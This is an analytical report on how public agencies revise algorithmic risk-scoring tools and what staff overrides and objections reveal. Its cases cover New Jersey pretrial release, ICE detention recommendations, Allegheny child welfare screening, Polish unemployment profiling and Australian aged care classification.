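Until 2017, every defendant in New Jersey had a constitutional right to bail. From 1 January that year, judges could detain people before trial without bail, and court staff began giving judges recommendations for release, some level of monitoring, or no release. These come from the Decision Making Framework, New Jersey's version of the release matrix. It combines the current charge with the Public Safety Assessment's violence flag and its two scores, for missing court and for new crime.

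The objections came from police and prosecutors, who do not make the final decision. On 7 April the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General (2017) wrote to ask Judge Glenn Grant, the acting head of the courts' administration, to count certain firearms offences as violent in the assessment itself, along with fleeing police in a vehicle in a way that risked death or injury. It also wanted the framework to recommend no release, whatever the scores, for anyone charged with these offences or accused of a new crime while on pretrial release, probation or parole.

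The office supported its requests with eight cases in which judges had released the defendant. It gave no override rate and no figures on how many people with such charges went on to offend. In three gun cases, prosecutors had not asked for detention, because they saw the low scores and the recommendations as practical obstacles. An override count would have missed their disagreement. In three other cases, prosecutors asked for detention and the judge refused, so the judges may not have been dissatisfied with the tool.

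New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Approves Changes to Pretrial Release Recommendations for Gun Crimes* announced in late May that thirteen weapons offences would lead to a recommendation of no release, and eight others to stricter monitoring. A defendant who already had pending charges from two earlier releases would also receive a recommendation of no release. This last rule was narrower than the prosecutors' request, which covered anyone accused of a new crime during a single release.

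The courts announced changes only to recommendations, not to the assessment's factors, points or list of violent offences. One of the prosecutors' examples shows the difference. Police had arrested a man who discarded a backpack containing a handgun, which he could not legally have because of a previous conviction.

| | Original framework | Same case after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Score for missing court | 3 | 3 |
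| Score for new crime | 3 | 3 |
| Violence flag | No | No |
| Recommendation | Release with monthly reporting | No release |

Adding gun possession to the list of violent offences would have changed what the assessment measured, while editing the framework changed only what the courts recommended for a given result. Under New Jersey Courts' *Public Safety Assessment New Jersey Risk Factor Definitions* (2018), staff answer yes to one of the assessment's factors if any current charge is on that list.

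Judge Grant said the decision was based on "a review of empirical data" and on legitimate concerns from people in the justice system. The Arnold Foundation, which created the assessment, had carried out an analysis, but the announcement includes no figures from it, so readers cannot tell whether people charged with the listed offences had reoffended more often than expected from their scores.

The effect of the change would also be hard to isolate. On 24 May, while the requests to the courts were still pending, the attorney general issued *Attorney General Law Enforcement Directive No. 2016-6 v2.0* (Porrino, 2017), which revised the instructions to police and prosecutors. Daily Voice's *NJ's Top Cop Revises Controversial Bail Reform Terms* reports that the directive created a presumption that prosecutors would seek an arrest warrant or detention for gun crimes and other offences. If judges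 detained more people on gun charges that summer, the reason could have been the new recommendations, the extra requests from prosecutors or both.

Grant issued another version of the framework in August 2022, after the legislature passed a new law on gun offences (*Criminal Justice Reform*, 2022).

### What officials edited and what they checked

| Case | Who disagreed, and how often | What officials changed | Whether disagreement prompted it | Evidence used |
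|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE, January 2014 | Supervisors, in about a quarter of recommendations | Points, cut-offs and matrix | Yes, according to ICE | Supervisors' own decisions |
| Federal probation, version 2.0 | Officers, in 9.4% of assessments | Added a violence rating | Not documented | Research on predicting violence |
| Chicago and Multnomah | No override rate given | Cut-off for detention | No | Detention rates in tests |
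| Multnomah, community ties | County staff, no rate given | Points for one item | Concern about Latino youths, not overrides | Monitoring of who was detained |
| Nebraska, 2013 to 2025 | Officers, in 40 to 45% of cases | Nothing | Not applicable | Missed hearings and new offences, for a draft only |
| New Jersey, 2017 | Police and prosecutors, no rate given | Recommendations for certain charges | Yes, in part | Case examples and an analysis by the tool's creator |

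The clearest test against outcomes was in Nebraska, which had not yet adopted a new tool. Disagreement clearly helped to prompt an edit in two cases, ICE and New Jersey. ICE relied on what its supervisors already did, and New Jersey published no outcome figures. Multnomah measured its tool's effects, but only on detention.

New Jersey's approach has a practical advantage over ICE's because researchers can still test the assessment across the periods before and after the edit. A score of 3 for new crime means the same thing in both periods. ICE changed the points and the cut-offs together, so a medium rating in 2014 no longer described the same people as a medium rating in 2013.

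The disadvantage is that everyone charged with a listed offence receives the same recommendation, whatever their score. Steinhart's warning about long mandatory detention lists applies here too, although a New Jersey judge can still release the defendant. Each offence that officials add to the list reduces the number of cases in which the score can affect the recommendation, even if the assessment remains just as accurate.

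## Revisions in child welfare, employment and care services

Agencies also use scoring tools to decide which families to investigate, how to help unemployed people and how much home care to fund. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, replaced its child welfare tool with a new version after two years. Poland stopped scoring unemployed people in 2019. Australia barred assessors from changing the level of home care that its algorithm assigns to an older person. The government is preparing a narrow exception after a year of protest.

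### Allegheny County's hotline score

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model, produces the scores from 1 to 20 that call screeners and supervisors see at the county's child welfare hotline. It uses hundreds of pieces of information about each person involved in a call. A higher score means a greater chance that the child will later have to leave home, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' description of the tool, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

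The screen marks an investigation as mandatory for the highest scores, but the screener and supervisor can decide against one, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff followed the flag in 61 per cent of flagged calls.

That would be far above the normal range for prisons. But the department had planned for staff to disagree. Its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019) described the score as additional information that should never override a worker's clinical judgement. Some departures from the score were well founded, since staff were less likely to investigate calls that a computer fault had flagged by mistake.

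The county replaced the first version in December 2018.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In use | August 2016 to November 2018 | From December 2018 |
| Outcome predicted | A later placement in care, or another call about the child | A later placement in care |
| Records dropped or added | Included public benefit records | Dropped public benefit records and added birth records |
| Screen | Original display | Redesigned display |

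Staff had some opportunity to influence these changes. Before the launch, the department planned to interview call screeners informally during the tool's first weeks of use. It later surveyed them for a process evaluation, *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019). Half the screeners were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately, and full-time staff were slightly less confident than part-time staff. The screeners' main worry was that the tool could not account for a family's circumstances, such as services that were already helping. They found the tool easy to use and suggested technical improvements.

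Those suggestions may have influenced the new display, but the department's web page for *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) attributes the second version to an independent evaluation and a commitment to keep improving the tool. It does not mention overrides. The changes of data source, listed in the department's methodology report, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), do not obviously address the screeners' main worry either, because a birth record cannot show that a parent is doing well in treatment this month.

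The screen now also has a default to close some low-scoring calls. The department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) describes a "low-risk protocol" for calls that score 12 or less when every child in the family is at least 7 years old. For a family with children aged 8 and 11 and a score of 9, the default is to close the call. If the family also has a four-year-old and the score is the same, staff decide without a default.

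Supervisors regularly override both defaults, but the override rate is hard to compare over time. Investigating the family with the score of 9 now counts as an override, but it did not when only high scores had a default. Adding a default could therefore raise the number of overrides even if staff decide every call as they did before.

The county did not rely on overrides to judge the tool. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) examined whether staff investigated a larger share of higher-risk children, whether investigators then took further action, and whether fewer children were the subject of later calls or removals. These measures can show that a tool is failing even when staff agree with it, which ICE's measures could not do. They still cannot isolate the effect of the score, because the county changed its policies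 and practice at the same time.

### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring tool to measure how employable people were. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020), a study of the tool, describes how staff put every unemployed person into one of three profiles after a computer-based interview. The profile determined which kinds of help with finding work the person could apply for. Niklas, a researcher on human rights and technology, reports that 2 per cent of unemployed people were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III.

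Profile III reduced a person's chance of getting help. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be assigned to it, according to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions.

Counsellors had to fit what people told them into a fixed list of answers. One question asked for the main obstacle to returning to work and had 22 possible answers. If a woman explained that her village had no bus and her mother needed care, the counsellor had to choose the closest answer. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, another study of the scheme, reports that the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and the answers from unemployed people to prevent them from manipulating the result. This also made it hard for them to notice when a counsellor had chosen badly.

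AlgorithmWatch cites an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80 per cent said the system should change. Even if counsellors almost never changed a finished profile, that would not mean they agreed with the tool. A counsellor who thought profiling was pointless had no particular reason to change one person's profile. One who thought a profile unfair could choose a different answer during the interview, so the computer produced the preferred profile and the record showed no disagreement.

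The evaluation is a limited measure of dissent. It counted job centres, so an office with five counsellors may have weighed as much as one with fifty. It also did not identify the people whom the tool had placed wrongly. It was evidence that the scheme needed attention, but officials could not have used it to decide which answers or points to change.

Many unemployed people also complained under administrative law about the outcome of their profiling. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, studied the scheme using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. It called for a right to appeal against the profile.

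Poland's Human Rights Commissioner brought the main legal challenge, referring the scheme to the Constitutional Court. The commissioner objected mainly that parliament should have specified in legislation what data the tool could use, which had little to do with whether the profiles were accurate or useful to staff. The government eventually decided to scrap the system instead of revising the scores.

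### Australia's home care algorithm

Australia introduced a new aged care law and the Support at Home programme on 1 November 2025. An older person has an assessment, in person or by telephone, before receiving help at home. The assessor records the person's health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns a *classification*, one of eight levels of funding for ongoing care. A separate algorithm rates how urgently the person needs that care. An official called an assessment delegate formally approves the result.

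The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released papers under freedom of information law that describe how the classification algorithm works. The algorithm first considers what a person can do unaided, then how well existing help meets their needs, and finally any "compounding factors" that make the case more complex than others with similar needs. The government's published rules included the first two steps but not the equations for the compounding factors.

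Assessors may not override the classification for ongoing home support. If the algorithm assigns level 3 and the assessor believes the person needs level 4, the assessor must accept level 3. According to the papers, assessors may override it only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care and rehabilitation. The department made no exception for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, though it told assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests during the assessment.

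HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, reports that earlier guidance, from May 2025, let assessors accept or adjust the tool's result. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry the government had already decided to remove that power before the 2024–25 budget. The ban therefore did not begin as a response to assessors overriding the new programme's results. The department cited legal advice on the new rules and a wish to treat people with similar needs alike.

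The department had tried the assessment questions in 22,002 assessments in 2023. Its consultants, Taylor Fry, reviewed the data for a system that would operate alongside funding decisions made by people. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before it affected funding. Their review did not cover whether it worked well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

More than 200,000 further assessments, completed in 2024–25, informed changes to the algorithm. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later noted that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and the legislation. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that the department did not consult anyone on the final algorithm.

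The rules prohibited assessors from overriding the classification, but the software still had an override function, which prompted them for a reason. The department planned to monitor this function and raise any improper use with the organisations that employed the assessors. It promised to be supportive while they adjusted. In Australia, managers would use this kind of record to correct staff, whereas ICE had treated frequent overrides as a reason to change its tool.

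### What assessors objected to

Assessors objected mainly that the algorithm gave people too little care and that they could not correct it. HelloCare (2026) quotes assessors who compared the process to "Russian roulette", including one who resigned in protest. Lynda Henderson, who represented older people on the group that helped shape the original tool, said the final version lacked the flexibility the group had intended. A consumer representative on the government's advisory panel called it "robo aged care" and said its purpose was to cut spending. The phrase refers to Robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare benefits.

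In February 2026, Monique Ryan, an independent MP, put the same phrase to the aged care minister, Sam Rae. He replied that the algorithm relied on what assessors entered and did not replace them (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The department also attributed wrong results to assessors' answers, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*.

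Some wrong results probably come from wrong answers, and the department lets a delegate request a correction within 42 days of the decision. This procedure does not help when every answer is accurate and the resulting level still seems too low, because the assessor's disagreement is with the rules.

Nobody has established how often the algorithm gets the level wrong. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples. They show that the complaints were not confined to a few families, but there is no total to compare them with. The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct.

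### What the government changed in 2026

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026, and the Australian Human Rights Commission publicly supported it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). By the start of July the Senate had passed a bill to restore overrides. The Greens, the Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored the bill, and the governing Labor Party voted against it.

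The bill would let assessors overturn a result that understates a person's needs or urgency, but not lower a level they think too generous. If it became law, nearly every override would raise the level of care, so officials could not conclude from this pattern that the tool was usually too strict. The prison guideline that overrides should split about evenly between higher and lower levels would not work here.

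Aged Care Insite quotes an opponent saying that such broad discretion would "risk undermining fairness" and slow people's access to care. The concern about fairness is reasonable, because two people with the same needs could receive different levels depending on who assessed them. Delay also matters, because about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025 and the average wait was 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. But an assessor with the power to override could settle a disputed level immediately, while the government's proposal adds another stage.

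Under that proposal, a clinical delegate could refer a complex case to the department when the algorithm's result does not reflect the person's needs. CareVision's *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026) reported in July that officials were still working out the details. The government expects the route to open in January 2027 and to be used only in exceptional circumstances.

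The Ombudsman published his findings on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he concluded the department had administered the system unreasonably. He recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department noted the recommendation and pointed to its narrower plan.

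Three weeks earlier the department had published information about the classification algorithm. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether independent specialists could use the information to recalculate people's results. The government has also ordered an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

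In late November a parliamentary committee also recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). So far the government has explained more of the algorithm and promised a limited exception, but assessors still cannot change the level of ongoing home care themselves.

### Objections without an override rate

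When assessors asked what would happen if they disagreed with the algorithm, the department's prepared answer was that the older person could request a review. The older person or a registered supporter must request it within 28 days of receiving the decision. An assessor's disagreement therefore leads to a review only if the older person also objects and has the energy to pursue it.

People generally request a review because they think their level of care is too low, while those who receive more care than they need have little reason to complain. The share of reviews that change a result is therefore not the algorithm's error rate. An administrator who learned only from these reviews would make the tool more generous, whether or not it was too strict overall. In detention, the bias is towards harsher tools.

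People who accept a low level do not appear in the reviews. Some may agree with it, but others may be too ill to object, miss the deadline or not know that their assessor thought the level was wrong.

Objections in the press and in parliament are even harder to count. A resignation or a list of 150 cases can draw attention to a fault, but doesn't show how many similar cases went well. Cases are also more likely to be raised this way when the person has a persistent family, a care provider willing to complain or a sympathetic MP. These objections can be effective even if they aren't representative. In Australia they led to an investigation and a promise of change within a year.

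Assessors may also express disagreement through their answers. The Australian algorithm uses these answers to set the level, so an assessor who cannot change the level directly may be tempted to exaggerate a client's frailty. There is no evidence of how often this happens. Publishing the algorithm would help families and experts find mistakes, but it would also make it easier to work out which answers lead to a higher level.

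An agency can forbid overrides and still record dissent by asking staff whether they agree with each result, as ICE does. A similar question in the Australian tool would show how often, across all cases, assessors thought the level was too low or too high, without changing anyone's care. The tool already has space for their comments, but someone would have to read and classify them to calculate a dissent rate.

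## What a revision does to later decisions

A revision rarely takes the decision away from staff. ICE supervisors, for example, could still release people after the June 2017 revision. When staff keep the decision, a revision matters only if it changes their choices. Otherwise, it makes their existing practice official.

### How an edit reaches a decision

The tool's recommendation stands unless someone objects. A supervisor with many files to clear and no strong view about one of them will probably accept it. Changing the recommendation therefore changes the result mainly when staff are undecided.

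Revising a tool can also change which choice takes more work. ICE staff have to explain a decision only when they disagree with the tool, so changing its recommendation from release to detention means that staff who want release are now the ones who must explain. Even a little paperwork can affect what officials do. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, cites Mummolo's finding that after the New York City Police Department began requiring more documentation for street stops, officers stopped fewer people and found contraband more often when they searched.

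Finally, a recommendation affects who gets the blame for a bad result. Albright describes this with a simple model of a bail judge who cares about reputation. If the judge sets money bail, the defendant may be unable to pay and stay in jail, which has some cost for the judge. If the judge releases the defendant without bail, the only cost comes from a new crime or a missed hearing. The judge sets money bail when

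chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance of detention × cost of detaining

Suppose half of the defendants who receive money bail cannot pay it, and the judge considers blame for misconduct five times as bad as detaining someone. The judge will set bail for anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 10 per cent. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, because the judge can point to it afterwards, that threshold rises to 20 per cent. A defendant with a 15 per cent chance of misconduct is now released without bail, although the judge's estimate of the risk is the same.

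A judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain is more exposed to blame than one who had no recommendation. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill. Critics objected partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

Revising a scoring tool does not change decisions that the law dictates. The American Immigration Council's *ICE’s Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can’t Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws* (2015) reports that ICE still detained 80 per cent of the people it arrested in fiscal year 2013, when its Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) was new.

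### ICE's edit of 5 June 2017

Hausman's article measures the effect of the edit that ended the RCA's release recommendations. At the same time, ICE altered the flight scores and made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. After the edit, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases in ten.

Hausman used a *regression discontinuity in time*, which compares decisions just before a date with decisions just after it. The researcher fits one trend to the release rate before the change and another to the rate after it, then measures the gap between them on the date of the change. If the rate had drifted down from 13 per cent in March to 10 per cent at the start of June, and was 5 per cent a week later, the researcher would attribute only the sudden 5-point drop to the edit and treat the earlier 3 points as part of a trend. This distinction is useful because ICE's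 leaders had been pressing for more detention since February, and that pressure could have lowered the release rate gradually without any edit.

The method assumes that nothing else affecting release changed on the same day. It also assumes that the people ICE assessed just before the edit were similar to those it assessed just after, and that staff did not hurry or delay decisions so that the old or new rules would apply.

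Hausman found that releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10 to about 5 per cent of all decisions. For every 1,000 people assessed, about 50 more stayed in detention without bond.

After the revision, staff overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, which was not enough to keep their decisions the same. An invented example shows how large an increase that would have taken. Suppose the original tool assessed 1,000 people, recommending release for 60 and detention for 700 and referring 240 to a supervisor. Staff released 100 people, including 7 whom the tool had recommended detaining, an override rate of 1 per cent. The revised tool refers 80 of the same 1,000 people and recommends detention for the other 920. To release the same 100 people, 27 of whom are among the new referrals, staff would have to override 73 detention recommendations, or 8 per cent.

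Officers became a little more willing to recommend release against the tool's advice, but supervisors also became more likely to overrule those recommendations, which cancelled some of the increase.

The study is good evidence that the software update as a whole changed decisions. As Hausman acknowledges, it cannot separate the effect of removing the release recommendation from the effect of the new flight scores. The fall in referrals also took effect on the same date. If headquarters sent field offices a message with the update telling them to detain more people, the study's estimate would include the effect of that message too.

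### What earlier edits changed in New York

ICE's decisions followed the RCA only loosely at first. In the February 2013 figures, the RCA recommended release for 0.8 per cent of people and detention without bond for 47 per cent, but supervisors released 10 per cent and detained 76 per cent without bond. The RCA referred another 20 per cent of cases to supervisors for a decision. Even if they detained everyone in those cases without bond, they must have overridden the RCA to detain at least another 9 per cent of people.

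In the tool's first 17 months, supervisors refused bond in two-thirds of the cases where the tool recommended it. If they had kept doing so, the February 2015 edit, which ended bond recommendations, would have matched their decisions in those cases. Nationally, it could have changed the result only for the remaining third, whom supervisors had been releasing or offering bond.

In New York, by contrast, the revision came with a large change in practice. The *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), written for the New York Civil Liberties Union's side in a lawsuit against ICE, analyses 20,433 decisions by the city's field office. Up to 13 February 2015, the tool recommended bond in 21 per cent of cases. Supervisors set bond in 18 per cent of cases in 2013 and 2014, almost as often as the tool recommended it, but in only one of 1,524 cases in 2016.

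The table gives release rates for all cases and for people with a low rating on both flight and public safety. The declaration's running totals allow 2017 to be split at the date of the edit.

| Period | All cases: released | All cases: bond set | Low on both: tool recommended release | Low on both: released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (from 7 January) | 18.6% | 21.6% | 37% | 41% |
| 2014 | 26.1% | 14.3% | 71% | 54% |
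| 2015 | 6.0% | 2.3% | 64% | 23% |
| 2016 | 5.5% | 0.1% | 73% | 42% |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 4.2% | 0.2% | 95% | 20% |
| 6 June to 31 December 2017 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 2% |
| 2018 | 1.4% | under 0.1% | 0% | 3% |
| 2019 (to 30 September) | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 3% |

The January 2014 revision made the flight score more lenient. In 2014, New York supervisors released a larger share of people than in 2013 and set bond for a smaller share, but they detained 60 per cent without bond in both years. The revision may have helped some people go home without paying bond, but there is no sign that it reduced detention without bond.

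The fall in releases in 2015 is too broad for the edit to explain fully. People with two low ratings could still get a release recommendation, and most did, yet their release rate dropped from 54 to 23 per cent. Supervisors must have become less willing to follow the recommendation, or the people in this group must have changed. The new enforcement priorities could have caused either. ICE assessed only half as many people in New York in 2015 as in 2014, and it was supposed to be concentrating on recent arrivals and people with serious records.

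In the first five months of 2017, the tool recommended release for 148 of the 155 people with two low ratings. Supervisors released 31 of the 155, so they must have detained at least 116 of the 148 (78 per cent) without bond. Koulish and Evans report a much lower override rate for May, almost 40 per cent, because their figure covers everyone at low risk to public safety, including people with higher flight ratings whom the tool would not have released.

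Much of the drop in New York came before the edit. The release rate for people with two low ratings fell by 22 points between 2016 and early 2017, while the tool still recommended release for nearly all of them. It fell by another 18 points afterwards. Overrides were rising from month to month that spring, so the rate was probably already below 20 per cent by the start of June, and the edit's effect was probably smaller than 18 points. The declaration attributes the change in final decisions to the change in recommendations, which is too strong for this group. Hausman's later article is better evidence that the edit had an effect, because it isolates the drop at the date of the edit. Its starting rate of 10 per cent is more than twice New York's rate just before the edit, which suggests that the release rate had further to fall in other offices.

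After the edit, the tool referred most people with two low ratings to a supervisor, without recommending either release or detention. In 2018 it referred 144 of 163 such people. Supervisors released 5 of the 163 and detained nearly everyone else, mostly without a recommendation from the tool to do so. Either removing the release recommendation was enough to lead supervisors to detain these people, or they would have detained them whatever the tool recommended.

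The annual release rates for all cases also depend on whom ICE arrested. Koulish and Evans present the same annual totals as covering only people whom the law did not require ICE to detain. According to the declaration, however, only 1,854 of the more than 3,200 people refused release in 2018 belonged to that group. If the share of people the law required ICE to detain grew, the overall release rate would have fallen even if supervisors treated everyone else as before. But ICE was also arresting more low-risk people. The number of people it assessed with two low ratings rose from 113 in 2016 to 244 in 2017. The lawsuit argued, in a passage quoted by The Intercept (2020), that releases should therefore have gone up.

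### Kentucky's recommendations to judges

A change to Kentucky's bail system makes it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score. From March 2011 to June 2013, the state scored defendants with the same 12 questions. A score of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Court officers could tell judges the risk level over the telephone, but not the score. On 8 June 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk, and the scoring did not change.

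*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the tool's questions. A defendant with another case pending (7 points), a previous misdemeanour conviction (2), a missed hearing (2) and a history of drug use (2) scores 13, so the judge hears "moderate" and, from June 2011, a recommendation not to require money. If the defendant has also lost a job and has no verified means of support, that adds 1 point, and the judge hears "high" and no recommendation.

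Unlike ICE in 2014, Kentucky was trying to change existing practice. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32 per cent of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching what judges already did would have covered scores below 4 instead of below 14.

After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent. Albright estimated this by comparing them with high-risk defendants, who received no new recommendation and whose release rate hardly changed. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13, including among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that those people were low risk, so new information is unlikely to explain the increase.

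The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase could have come from that requirement rather than the recommendation. To separate the two, Albright compared people just above and just below the cut-offs between risk levels. In the months before the law, judges were more lenient towards people just below the low-to-moderate cut-off than people just above it, by 7.9 points, compared with 9.9 points afterwards. If the label had the same effect whenever judges heard it, they must already have been using it in about 80 per cent of cases. At the moderate-to-high cut-off, where the recommendation stopped, the gap grew by 6.2 points after the law. Up to 1.6 of those points could have come from judges newly hearing the risk level. The recommendation therefore added between 4.6 and 6.2 points to a rate of 16 per cent, an increase of roughly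 30 to 40 per cent. The data from before the law cover less than three months, so the estimates at the cut-offs are less certain than the overall increase.

The effect on who stayed in jail was much smaller. According to figures from the American Constitution Society (2018), the pretrial release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 per cent after the assessment became mandatory. If judges had always followed the recommendations, it would have risen by 37 points. The two results are compatible because defendants who pay money bail are also released. Many of the people who benefited from the recommendation would probably have paid bail without it, so it saved them a payment and perhaps some hours in jail.

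In a 2024 version of the study, Albright found that Black defendants gained less from the same recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to it. A revision that treats everyone with the same score alike can therefore still widen a gap between groups if staff adopt it unevenly.

### Why judges and ICE officers respond differently

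Both judges and ICE staff often reject lenient recommendations. After the 2011 law, Kentucky judges still set money bail for more than half of the defendants for whom the state advised against it. Before the 2017 edit, ICE officers overrode well over half of the RCA's release recommendations. Judges and ICE officers differ much more in how they treat recommendations to detain. The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied overrode more than half of them, while ICE officers almost never did. Hausman knows of no other setting where staff so rarely depart from a recommendation to detain.

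Hausman suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain this. A judge who releases someone against the tool's advice may face criticism in the press or at the next election, but unlike an ICE officer, has no supervisor who can reverse the decision the same day. The agency's leadership in 2017 also favored detention, so officers could safely follow a recommendation to detain, while a recommendation to release gave them little protection from managers who wanted more detention. Part of the difference comes from the law, however. ICE must detain many of the people the RCA recommends detaining, so a comparison with bail judges is fair only for the rest.

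Independence also lets judges pursue aims that a tool leaves out. Virginia gave judges a risk assessment when they sentenced people for felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response but systematically departed from the recommendations. They rejected 57 per cent of recommendations for diversion (an alternative to imprisonment) and 27 per cent of recommendations against it. They were also lenient with young defendants, whose scores were high because young people reoffend more often. A judge may think that youth makes someone less blameworthy as well as more likely to reoffend, and no superior can require the judge to follow the score.

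The effect on judges may not last. A 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. *Ghosting the Machine* concludes from research in other states that the effects of such tools have mostly been small and have tended to fade. At ICE's New York office, by contrast, the release rate did not recover. Supervisors released 2 per cent of people with two low ratings in the rest of 2017 and 3 per cent in both 2018 and 2019. The administration's policy also stayed in place over those years and could have kept releases low on its own.

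Nobody has tested the same edit on judges and on subordinate officers. The comparison involves different tools, laws and populations, which could explain some of the contrast.

### Effects on flight, crime and welfare

A change in decisions is not necessarily an improvement. Detaining more people prevents some from absconding, but it also holds others who would have come to court. Few studies have measured these consequences, and most of those examine the introduction of a tool or programme rather than a revision to an existing one. The most useful for Kentucky is *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025), which examines a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without a judge's decision.

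| Change | Measured effect on decisions or detention | Measured effect on later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ICE's edit, June 2017 | Releases fell by about half | None measured |
| Kentucky's recommendations, June 2011 | Release without money bail rose by 15 points | None measured in Albright's study of the recommendations |
| Kentucky's automatic release | Hours in detention fell by 43% | Missed hearings rose by 3.3 points; new arrests rose by 0.7 points, which could be chance |
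| Virginia's sentencing tool | Sentences rose for high scores and fell for low ones, with no detectable fall in imprisonment | No robust fall in reoffending |

Automatic release in Kentucky greatly reduced detention, but it came with somewhat more missed hearings. Simply reversing those figures would not give a sound estimate of what ICE gained from detaining more people, because the programme covered low-level arrests and people facing deportation have different reasons to attend hearings or abscond.

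ICE could estimate the edit's effect on absconding by comparing people assessed just before it with people assessed just after. Suppose that just before the edit, ICE released 100 of every 1,000 people it assessed, and 12 of them later absconded, while just after the edit it released 50 of every 1,000, and 5 absconded. For every 1,000 people assessed, the edit would have led ICE to detain 50 more people, which would have prevented 7 from absconding. The other 43 would have stayed in contact with the authorities if released. Hausman's study measured only the decisions, so this calculation would also need records of who absconded. It relies on the same assumptions as that study.

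The effect on the detained people's welfare is also unknown. McKay notes that even a few days in jail can make someone lose a job and make a guilty plea more likely. Koulish and Evans list similar harms in immigration detention, and add that it is hard to find a lawyer from inside. The extra 50 detentions in every 1,000 decisions therefore probably did harm, but how much depends on how long each person was held. People whom the law does not require ICE to detain can ask an immigration judge to release them, which may take weeks or months. If judges later released many of those affected, the edit added less time in detention than the drop in ICE's own releases suggests.

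*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which hundreds of social workers used an algorithm while deciding how to respond to reports of child maltreatment. It finds that human oversight of the algorithm can improve both efficiency and equity. An agency could test a revision in the same way, by giving some staff the old version and others the new one and tracking what happens to the families.

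## What a revision does to the data used next

A revision changes what is in the records that an agency later uses to judge the tool or build its next version. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 people low scores, and 10 per cent of them would miss a hearing or commit a new offence if released. Under the old version, staff release 600 and detain 400. Administrators then change the recommendation for this group to detention, and staff release only 50 of the next 1,000 people with low scores.

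### Fewer outcomes

If the people released are typical of the group, about 60 of the 600 fail. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to push an estimate from the true rate, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 600) = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points

With 50 people released, about 5 fail and the standard error is 4.2 percentage points. The agency could estimate from the old records that the failure rate was probably between 8 and 12 per cent. With the new records, it could only narrow the rate to between about 2 and 18 per cent, and it would need twelve times as many assessments to regain the lost precision.

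ICE's New York office had even fewer releases to learn from. In 2018 it released 5 of the 163 people rated low risk for both flight and public safety. If a tenth of such people abscond, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of those five did. By 2019, according to Koulish and Evans, ICE was detaining nearly everyone without bond, whatever their risk level, so it had few releases for testing any part of the scale.

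Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, gave this difficulty its name. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) writes it as

Y = D × Y*

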